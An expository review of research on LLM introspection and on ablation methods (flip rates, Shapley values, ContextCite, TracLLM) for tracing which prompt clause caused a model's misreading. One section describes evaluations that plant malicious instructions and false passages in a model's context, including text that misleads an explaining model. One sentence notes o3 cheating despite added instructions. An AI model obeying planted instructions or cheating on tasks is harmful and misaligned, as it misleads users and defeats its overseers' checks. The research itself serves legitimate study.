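*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds the stricter requirement that the report come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "my answer came from a guess". When a model classifies a film review as positive, the classification also depends on the model's activations, but nobody regards it as a report about them.

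Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, includes a similar requirement among four criteria for introspective awareness. The other three are that the model's description of its internal state is accurate, that it would change if the state changed, and that this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Lindsey illustrates the fourth by imagining a model that is stimulated until it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence may be true, but the model may not have represented that fact before it produced the word.

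A developer diagnosing a misreading doesn't need the model's reports to meet the strictest demand, which is that they come from the model monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. The rule monitors nothing in their sense, but its reports could still be reliable, and an equally simple mechanism that reported which instruction had shaped the output would be useful to a developer. The causal criterion, that a report be caused by what it describes, matters more to the developer, because a report that is accurate only by coincidence may be wrong about the next error.

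### Reports that an outsider can match

Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models whether their own temperature, which controls how random their sampling is, was high or low. Before answering, each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. The models were no more accurate about themselves than other models that saw the same request and sentence, and no group did better than chance.

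This test is hard, though, because the sampling procedure applies the temperature after the model computes its scores for the next token, so the model can infer the setting only from the resulting text. Its failure here is therefore weak evidence about states that are part of its computation.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that do concern such states. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured from the activations how strongly the model held to its own knowledge, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group after seeing some examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only the model's initial representations of two names from the prompt, such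 as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time.

In another experiment, researchers derived a label from models' activations as the models read descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, then asked the models to predict it. When Singh and colleagues redefined the label so that it still described the activations but was unrelated to the conduct, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always guessing the more common label. They had probably been basing their predictions on the conduct.

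### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues gave the outside observer a better chance. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict some property of Llama's reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second character or whether Llama would choose the option that made more money. Neither could write out any reasoning, and the test used kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples.

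After training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples are unlikely to close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. Before training, the models predicted themselves about as accurately as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

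Testing both directions rules out the possibility that one model is better at prediction overall, but it doesn't rule out every other difference between the models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models with different training data or learning tendencies could each have an advantage at predicting themselves without any introspection. For instance, Llama might learn patterns in Llama's behaviour more easily than GPT-4o does.

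A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how it behaves. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A fixed difference between two models doesn't readily explain why the predictions followed the change.

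Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute that it would continue with "Fuji", then read off the second character, "u". This would explain why the trained models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply.

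Misread tasks usually involve long outputs too, and a user who wants to know what a model would do can run the prompt. Predicting an output is also different from knowing what led to it, since a model could correctly predict that it would build a scrolling page without having any information about why.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports of what drives a choice. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option $o$ with the higher score

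$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight for attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help in guessing the weights.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their own choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute.

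The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at $r = 0.54$ for GPT-4o and $r = 0.50$ for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Without the training on choices, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 and improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled.

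This is much closer to explaining a decision than predicting a character is. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, so a report about any one attribute could be far off. An outsider could also estimate the weights from many of the model's choices, as the researchers did. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may have made the models tend to state the right weights as a side effect. In that case, the models could report their weights without examining how they decide.

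In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the mechanism by repeating the experiment with open models, whose internal values researchers can inspect and change. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of Qwen3-32B and compared two versions saved at different points in training.

| Correlation | Early version | Later version |
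|---|---|---|
| Between the model's choices and the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between the model's reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The early version already chose well but gave poor reports, so a model that does a task well may still report on it inaccurately. After training, two smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose well, but their reports tended to be the reverse of their actual preferences.

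Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's weights layer by layer and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers closer to the input than the early version did. They speculate that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available in an early enough layer. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which forced it to store the preferences there. Its reports became much more accurate than when they trained later layers too.

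They also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones (identical patterns would score 1). When they switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other, the accurate models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate models to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

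Accurate reports therefore seem to share some causes with the choices they describe, at least in this setting. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. The preferences were also unusually simple, since five numbers fully described each one.

### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A model can report a state correctly by relying on something that merely correlates with it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass* and show that ordinary training easily produces it. They trained small models to report internal values, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron on a certain word. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the real values.

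The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value. For neurons in later layers and words further back in the text, the correlation between the report and the new value fell to chance. The models had presumably learned to infer the usual value from other information.

Their remedy was to overwrite values during training as well and teach the model to report the replacement. The training minimizes

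$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}}$ is the error in reporting values that arise naturally, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}}$ is the error in reporting replaced values, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$ measures how far the model's ordinary predictions have moved from the original model's. The numbers $w$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the three. Training with this loss removed most of the bypass, and its advantage over ordinary training was greater on text unlike the training text. But a model trained to report on some neurons and layers could not report on others.

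This casts doubt on any method that trains explanations only by rewarding correct ones. A model could learn what usually causes errors like its own, and its explanations would then be right most of the time but wrong in unusual cases, when a developer most needs them. The remedy is also hard to apply to misreadings, because researchers can set a neuron to a chosen value but have no comparably precise way to change how a model has interpreted "pagination".

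### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey avoided the problem of unknown causes by creating the internal state that the model was asked to report. He obtained a vector for a concept such as dust by recording a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

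Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials with the best settings. It didn't claim to notice one in any of the 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer yes more often.

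Some failures were odd, such as when the model was given the vector for "ocean" and replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful replies contained descriptions that nobody could verify, such as how intense the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up. The ability also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the concept.

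Singh and colleagues argue that the model may detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. They tested open models because outside researchers can't alter the activations of the Claude models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often distinguish injections from normal trials, as Claude had, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections.

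Adding "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer didn't solve the problem. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the simpler test and failed this one. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind, so its results can't show what a successful detector relies on.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) responded to this objection in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* with a task in which the text never changes. They injected a vector at one of ten words, or at none, and the model had to give the word's position or answer "none". Guessing a position would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, accuracy on injected trials was 44% for a Llama model, 54% for a Qwen model and 66% for a Gemma model. The Llama model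 also named a position in over a third of the trials without an injection.

The researchers traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, and "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position.

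Zou and colleagues consider detecting an anomaly a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report isn't a direct translation of it into words. The disagreement is partly about terminology. It makes little difference to the developer, because an agent that can report only that something in its processing was unusual, or where the anomaly occurred, still can't identify the instruction it misread.

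An injected vector may also be unusually easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as large as a typical activation into a 32-billion-parameter model's activations for one of nine sentences. The model identified the sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple classifier reading its activations did so 99.1% of the time. With an untrained model, whose weights were random, the classifier still identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A model can therefore succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

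### From inserted concepts to the reasons for a decision

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a user asking a model whether it meant what it wrote. He put an unrelated word, "bread", into the transcript as if it were the model's reply, then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the text before that word, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it.

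The transcript was the same both times, so an outsider reading it would have had no basis for giving different answers. The model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. This is good evidence that the model has privileged access to something like an intention, although the reason it gave for the word was false, since Lindsey had inserted the word.

Such access could help distinguish a misreading from a slip. If a model writes a secret code that it had decided to leave out, its earlier activations might not match the output, and it might correctly report that it had not intended to write the code. However, Lindsey tested words that he had inserted, not the model's own slips. An agent that took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling would presumably report that it had meant to build the scrolling page. That report would be correct, but the developer would still not know which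 part of the specification had led to the misreading.

In one test of whether models know what influences them, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted them with 76.5% accuracy. Llama therefore had no advantage over an observer in this test. Asking whether the Pushkin example changed the answer about crows is the same kind of question.

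The evidence that models can report an inserted concept is stronger than the evidence that they can report why they made a decision. The best results on decisions concern stable preferences, most of which researchers had trained into the model, over a few named attributes. None of these experiments tested whether a model could identify which words in a request had led it to the wrong task. So a developer has little reason to trust a model's explanation of its own misreading more than an explanation from another capable model with the same transcript.

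## Which part of the instruction caused the misreading?

Anyone who can rerun the model can use an ablation to find out which words influenced an agent, without asking the agent. But an ablation takes repeated runs, because the same specification can produce different outputs by chance.

### Measuring the effect of one clause

1. Split the specification into units, such as sentences, list items or examples. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, split prompts at headings, list items and other dividers, then have a language model merge short fragments and break up run-on clauses.
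2. Decide what counts as a change. For an arithmetic problem it could be a different final number, and for the pagination request it could be whether the page keeps loading as the visitor scrolls.
3. Run the full specification several times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Remove or replace one unit, leave everything else as it was, and run the task as many times again.
5. Calculate the *flip rate*, the share of outputs that changed. Then restore the unit and move on to the next one.

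If the full specification always gives the same answer, the flip rate is simply the share of new answers that differ from it. If the answers vary, each one needs something to be compared with. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, compare every answer from one version with every answer from the other:

$$g = 1 - \sum_{a} r_a\, c_a$$

Here $r_a$ is the share of runs with the original prompt that gave the answer $a$, and $c_a$ is the same share for the changed prompt. The sum is the share of pairs that match, so $g$ is the share that differ.

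This number can be high even when the change had no effect. If the model that queried the fashion database returns names two-thirds of the time and descriptions one-third of the time, two batches of runs with the same specification would disagree in 44% of pairs. A developer should therefore run the unchanged specification twice and use the disagreement between those batches as the baseline.

### Deleting, replacing and paraphrasing

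Deleting part of an instruction can remove more than the developer wants to test. For example, deleting "add pagination" leaves no task, so the output will change however the model interpreted "pagination". It's often better to replace the part with something of the same kind. In one test, Zeng and colleagues replaced an instruction to answer in dollars with one to answer in metres.

Paraphrasing an instruction can test whether its wording was ambiguous. The shop owner who asked for "customers who haven't ordered since March" could try "customers whose latest order was in March or earlier". If the list comes out right, the original wording was probably the problem. The owner should also try a paraphrase that is just as ambiguous, such as "customers with no orders since March". If that fixes the list too, the model may be sensitive to small changes in wording, and the first paraphrase may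 not have helped by being clearer.

### A worked example

Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours Kalinda and her mother need to finish a 360-piece puzzle together if Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. The prompt ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation gives. Together they place 6 pieces a minute, so the correct result is 360 ÷ 6 = 60 minutes, or 1 hour. The model answered 1 all five times, ignoring the instruction.

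The researchers then removed each of three components in turn and drew five new answers.

| Component removed | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working rates | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 |
| Requirement to convert the result to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5/5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0/5 |

The unit conversion changed the number the most, but 60 minutes is the same length of time as 1 hour. If the researchers had compared durations, only the answer of 30 would have counted as a change, and the flip rate would have been 1/5.

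The puzzle size and the rates also had a flip rate of only 1/5, although nobody can solve the problem without them. When they were missing, the model had nothing to calculate, so it guessed a small number of hours, and its usual guess happened to match the correct answer. So a component can be essential to the reasoning and still have a low flip rate.

### What five samples can establish

An exact 95% confidence interval for a flip rate leaves out the true rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. If the true rate were 72%, for instance, the chance of seeing one flip or none in five runs would be 2.5%.

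| Flips observed | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

Five samples are enough to show that the unit conversion mattered more than the "smaller number" instruction. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as 5/5 versus 0/5 would occur by chance about 8 times in 1,000. But five samples are too few to rank the other two components, because 1/5 and 0/5 are compatible with the same true rate.

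Testing many clauses makes false alarms likely. Suppose a model gives an odd answer in 10% of runs regardless of the prompt. Five runs will include at least one odd answer 41% of the time, so if a developer tests 20 irrelevant clauses with five runs each, about eight will seem to matter. To filter these out without running every clause many times, the developer can screen all the clauses with a few runs each and then retest the suspicious ones with 20 or more new runs.

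### An ignored clause has a flip rate of zero

If the person who wrote the puzzle prompt did want a smaller number, the model's error was to ignore that instruction. Yet the instruction scored 0/5, while a requirement the model had followed scored highest. The overlooked time window in the engineer's request is similar. Deleting it would probably have produced the same unfiltered list, so someone who looked only for the highest flip rate would not suspect it.

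A flip rate measures how much a clause controls the output, so a clause the model ignores scores zero. But a clause can also score zero because another clause gives the same instruction, or because the model would have done the same thing without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) illustrates the last possibility with a passage of software documentation. The passage supports the model's answer, but removing it may change nothing because the model may have learned the same fact in training.

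When a clause that should matter scores zero, the developer needs tests that give it a chance to have an effect.

| Test | With the time window | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Ask only for the issues within the window | If the filter appears, the model can apply the window, and something else in the full request may be interfering |
| Move | Put the window at the end of the request, or in the standing instructions | If the filter appears, its position mattered |
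| Stress | Narrow the window to five minutes, or say that issues outside it will break the report | If the list still doesn't change, the clause probably has very little influence |

If isolating the clause works, the developer can put it back in the full request and delete the other clauses one at a time. The developer should now measure how often the output respects the window, because most other changes don't matter. If deleting a clause brings the filter back, that clause was probably causing the model to omit it. Success in the stress test may come only from the added emphasis, as with any forceful rewording.

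### Scoring whether a removal fixes the error

Ablation becomes more useful for diagnosis when the developer knows the right output and can check whether a change brings the model closer to it. Chen and colleagues do this in Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization, a method for improving prompts automatically. In round $t$, they collect the examples $\mathcal{E}_t$ that the model got wrong under the current prompt $p$. They then mask each unit $u_k$ with neutral text and calculate

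$$s_k^{(t)} = \lambda s_k^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_t|} \sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in \mathcal{E}_t} \Big[ L\big(M(x;\, p \setminus u_k),\, y^*\big) - L\big(M(x;\, p),\, y^*\big) \Big]$$

Here $M(x; p)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, $y^*$ is the right answer, and $L$ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the previous round's score carries over.

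The units that do the most harm have the most negative scores. The sum includes only examples the model got wrong, so the second loss is always 1, and the difference is −1 if masking the unit fixes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If masking a unit fixes three examples out of ten, the average for that round is −0.3. No unit can have a positive score with this loss. A loss that gives partial credit allows positive scores, which mean that masking the unit made a bad answer worse.

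Chen and colleagues add a term for how much earlier edits to each unit helped, then edit the units with the highest totals. Taken literally, with the simple loss, the formula favours units whose removal fixed nothing. Reversing the sign would make more sense, so anyone who reuses the formula should check whether the software selects the highest or lowest totals.

The score also doesn't account for examples the model got right. A unit that causes three errors may be necessary for fifty correct answers, so deleting it could do more harm than good. An overlooked clause scores zero here too, since masking it can't fix the answer.

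### Clauses that matter only together

Removing one clause at a time can fail when clauses interact. Suppose the developer's standing instructions contain two rules, one against making visitors click through to more results and one in favour of loading content as they scroll. Either rule alone could lead the agent to build a scrolling page, so deleting just one rarely changes the result, and both have a flip rate near zero. The developer would see the effect only after deleting both.

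*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. A model reads that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Removing either statement undermines the conclusion, so a removal test identifies both. A test that gives the model only one statement at a time misses them, because neither supports the conclusion alone.

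The developer can tell these cases apart by running four versions of the specification: with both clauses, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. If either clause alone produces the error, they duplicate each other. If the error appears only when both are present, they cause it jointly. The puzzle prompt may contain a small interaction of this kind. The "smaller number" instruction had no visible effect while the model was answering in hours, but one of the five answers fell to 30 after the researchers removed the unit conversion.

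Testing every pair of clauses takes many runs. A specification with 30 clauses has 435 pairs, so removing each pair in turn and drawing 20 samples each time would take 8,700 runs.

One way to share out the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It averages how much a text $T_i$ adds to every possible selection $R$ of the other texts:

$$\phi(T_i) = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{T} \setminus \{T_i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!} \Big[ v(R \cup \{T_i\}) - v(R) \Big]$$

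Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all $n$ texts, and $v(R)$ is the probability that the model produces the output when it is given only the texts in $R$. Suppose that probability is always 0 or 1. If either of two texts is enough to produce the output, the one added first gets all the credit. Each is added first in half of the possible orders, so both score ½. If both texts are required, the one added second gets all the credit, and both again score ½. The Shapley value therefore identifies the responsible texts in either case but can't show whether one would have been enough or both were required.

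### Cheaper methods for long contexts

An agent's context may contain hundreds of passages, and some methods avoid testing each one with a full set of new outputs. The method introduced in *ContextCite* (2024) keeps the original output fixed and measures how likely the model would be to write it again with parts of the context missing. *AttriBoT* (2024) summarizes the steps:

1. Choose at random which sources to keep and which to remove, and do this many times.
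2. For each selection, compute the probability $P$ of the original response and convert it to $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, a scale without upper or lower limits.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the change on this scale from the sources that were removed, using Lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero.
4. Use each source's weight as its score.

This works with few ablations if only a few sources matter. Because the selections are random, some leave out both of two duplicate passages, so each can receive some weight. But the method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *AttriBoT* examines another way to save time, running the ablations on a smaller model, but finds that the scores then match the original model's less closely.

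TracLLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group contains one text. The number of calls to the model therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of texts. To score a group, TracLLM can measure the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others, as in the Shapley value, but it averages only the largest 20% of these effects. Averaging all of them would lower the score of a text that matters only alongside another, because adding it has no effect when the other is missing.

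To test these methods, Wang and colleagues planted texts that made a model give a wrong answer, so they knew the cause. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five places in a long document. In another, they added five false passages to the search results for a question. Each method selected the five texts it scored as most responsible for Llama 3.1 8B's answer. The table gives the share of the planted text that each method found.

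| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Time | False passages (Natural Questions) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 13% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| Give the model one text at a time | 77% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| Shapley value, estimated | 55% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| ContextCite | 60% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |
| Llama names its own sources | 17% | 2 s | 74% | 1 s |
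| GPT-4o names the sources | 60% | not given | 88% | not given |

Removing one text at a time did badly because each removal left four copies of the instruction in place. Giving the model one text at a time was fast, and it did nearly as well as TracLLM because each planted text was enough to cause the error alone. When the researchers planted two instructions that worked only together, this second method found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

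The last two rows show how well a model can name the sources of an answer. Llama did poorly on planted instructions and much better on false passages, which are easy to spot because their content matches the wrong answer. GPT-4o, a stronger outside model that seems to have been explaining Llama's answers, did far better than Llama on the planted instructions. But when the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the false passages, GPT-4o found only 50% of them, so a text that misleads one model can evidently also mislead a model asked to explain the error.

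Planted attacks are easier to trace than most misreadings because they contain the wrong answer or a command to give it, whereas nothing in the word "pagination" obviously points to a scrolling page. These methods also share the weaknesses of removal. When Trinh and colleagues trained models on documents that supplied part of the context, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, although the passages still supported the answers.

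Trinh and colleagues separately measure how much accuracy the model loses without the top-ranked passages and how much it regains with only those passages. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the benefit of the full context by itself. Removing it reduced that benefit by only 7%, because the other passages could largely replace it. A developer who ran only the removal test would have wrongly dismissed the passage as unimportant.

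### Can a model name the responsible part itself?

If a model could predict its own flip rates, many of these runs would be unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark to test this and related abilities, which they call *self-modelling*. A model succeeds if its claims about its own behaviour are correct, whether it relies on privileged access, clues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models.

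| Task | What the model must state |
|---|---|
| Flip decision | Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer |
| Output prediction | Its full output for a prompt |
| Flip rate | How likely an edit is to change its output |
| Self-accuracy | How likely it is to answer correctly |
| Confidence recall | The confidence it reported when it answered the prompt |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer |
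| Component attribution | Which of three parts would change its output most if removed |
| Edit proposal | An edit that would change its answer |
| Feature rate | How often its output would have a certain feature |

The prompts cover mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. A high raw score can be misleading, because if a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score $b$ of a dummy predictor from the model's own score $s$:

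$$\text{skill} = s - b$$

The dummy's answers depend only on how the model behaves overall, not on the individual example. For multiple-choice tasks it always gives the most common answer, and for numerical tasks it gives the average. A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the dummy.

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Even that may overstate how well models can identify the causes of their answers, because the dummy scores zero by definition on output prediction and edit proposal, so any success on those two tasks counts as skill. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.108 across all nine tasks, but −0.01 on the other seven.

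Component attribution is closest to what a developer wants to know. Six frontier models averaged 81% on it, but the benchmark's standard procedure accepts any of the tied components as correct, so a model can't be wrong when no removal changes the answer. The three open models that the researchers later trained had skill scores between −0.03 and 0.03.

### Where the predictions go wrong

In the puzzle example, Opus 4.7 chose the "smaller number" instruction as the most influential component. It reasoned that the instruction would push its answer below 1, although it had answered 1 every time. It made this prediction in a separate query that didn't include its earlier answers. When a user asks about an error, the model's answer is already in the conversation, and if Opus 4.7 had seen its "1", it might have noticed that it hadn't followed the instruction.

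Some newer models failed in a similar way after a simple edit to a math problem. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. When asked whether the note would change their answer, both answered no, because they would rely on the stated relationship.

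Opus 4.7 also predicted no change, which was counted as correct because it gave 622 in only 3 of 10 runs. All three models had described the most defensible way to do the arithmetic, which happened to match what Opus usually did. Users who ask a model what influenced it similarly risk getting an account of how the instructions should have affected it.

The benchmark may sometimes mark a correct answer wrong. In another example, Opus 4.7 had to say which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse a question about steroids. It chose a warning to assume the worst about the user, but the benchmark marked this wrong because a formatting instruction had caused one refusal in five runs and the warning had caused none. Five runs are too few to establish that difference. For the main comparison of 18 models, the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt. Averaging over many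 examples reduces this noise in a model's overall score, but it doesn't make the label for any one example reliable.

### Training models to predict their own changes

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models to answer such questions. They edited prompts from about 100 other datasets, recorded whether each model's answers changed, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. Responses in the required format earned an extra reward.

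| Model | Average skill before | Average skill after training on all tasks | Component attribution before | After training on all tasks | After training on component attribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.026 | −0.018 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.137 |

Part of the improvement came from learning to produce answers that the scoring program could parse. The researchers estimate that better predictions account for 38% of the gain in raw score for GPT-OSS-20B, 45% for Llama and 88% for Qwen, whose gain was the smallest. GPT-OSS-20B reached the same skill at component attribution, 0.138, after training only on feature-rate questions, which involve no ablation, so it is doubtful that the training taught the model much about which parts of a prompt affect it. Excluding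 output prediction and edit proposal, the average skill of all three models after training on all tasks was almost exactly zero, the same as the dummy's.

Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the gains to introspection. They conclude that a model's general capability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour it predicts is its own. When they trained models on flip-rate questions and had them predict each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The evidence is mixed, though, because Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

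They recommend checking a model's self-reports against tests before acting on them. They also suggest that the reports can supply hypotheses, though the benefits they measured were small. A developer with 30 clauses could ask a capable model which three most likely caused the misreading, and test those before rewriting anything. If none of them changes the output, the developer can remove half the clauses at a time, as in TracLLM's search, and then narrow down whichever half affects the output. This search can also miss an ignored clause, so any clause that the output plainly violates needs its own test.

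## Does telling the model what it misread correct it?

The developer who got a scrolling page might write back, "You misread 'pagination'. I meant separate pages that a visitor steps through." If the agent then builds separate pages, the explanation of its error may not be the reason. The reply also gave the agent a second attempt, told it that the first result was wrong, and supplied a detail that the request had left out, any of which might have been enough on its own.

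To find out which one mattered, the developer can compare messages that each add one thing to the message before.

| What the developer does | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Runs the original request again in a new conversation | A second attempt |
| Replies "That's wrong, try again" | The news that the first result was wrong |
| Replies "That's wrong. I want separate pages that a visitor steps through" | The missing detail |
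| Also writes "You took 'pagination' to mean loading more items on scrolling" | The explanation of the error |

With perhaps 20 runs of each, the difference between one row and the next estimates what that addition contributes. The estimates are imperfect because the second row also leaves the scrolling page in the conversation, and if the agent considered only two readings, it can infer from "that's wrong" which one the developer meant.

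Few studies use all four conditions, though Alkiek and colleagues subtracted the questions that the model got right anyway when sampled again. The messages may change little if the model didn't misread the request. For example, METR's added instructions barely reduced o3's cheating.

### Asking the model to try again

Early research on self-correction tested whether a model could improve an answer by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of that time could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback, such as the result of running their code. The paper also recommends comparing any such method with self-consistency, which draws several answers and takes the most common one. This comparison controls for the extra attempts a model gets when it criticizes and revises its answer.

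Models had difficulty correcting themselves partly because they had to find the mistake first. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), they could correct an error once someone told them where it was. This is a reason to point to the misread phrase instead of only asking for another attempt. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) disputes the general pessimism about self-correction with a prompting method that identifies and corrects wrong answers without outside feedback. Its test problems were short, averaging 52 words, and most answers were numbers or names. Even a model that checks its work well may miss a misreading, because it checks the answer against its own reading of the task.

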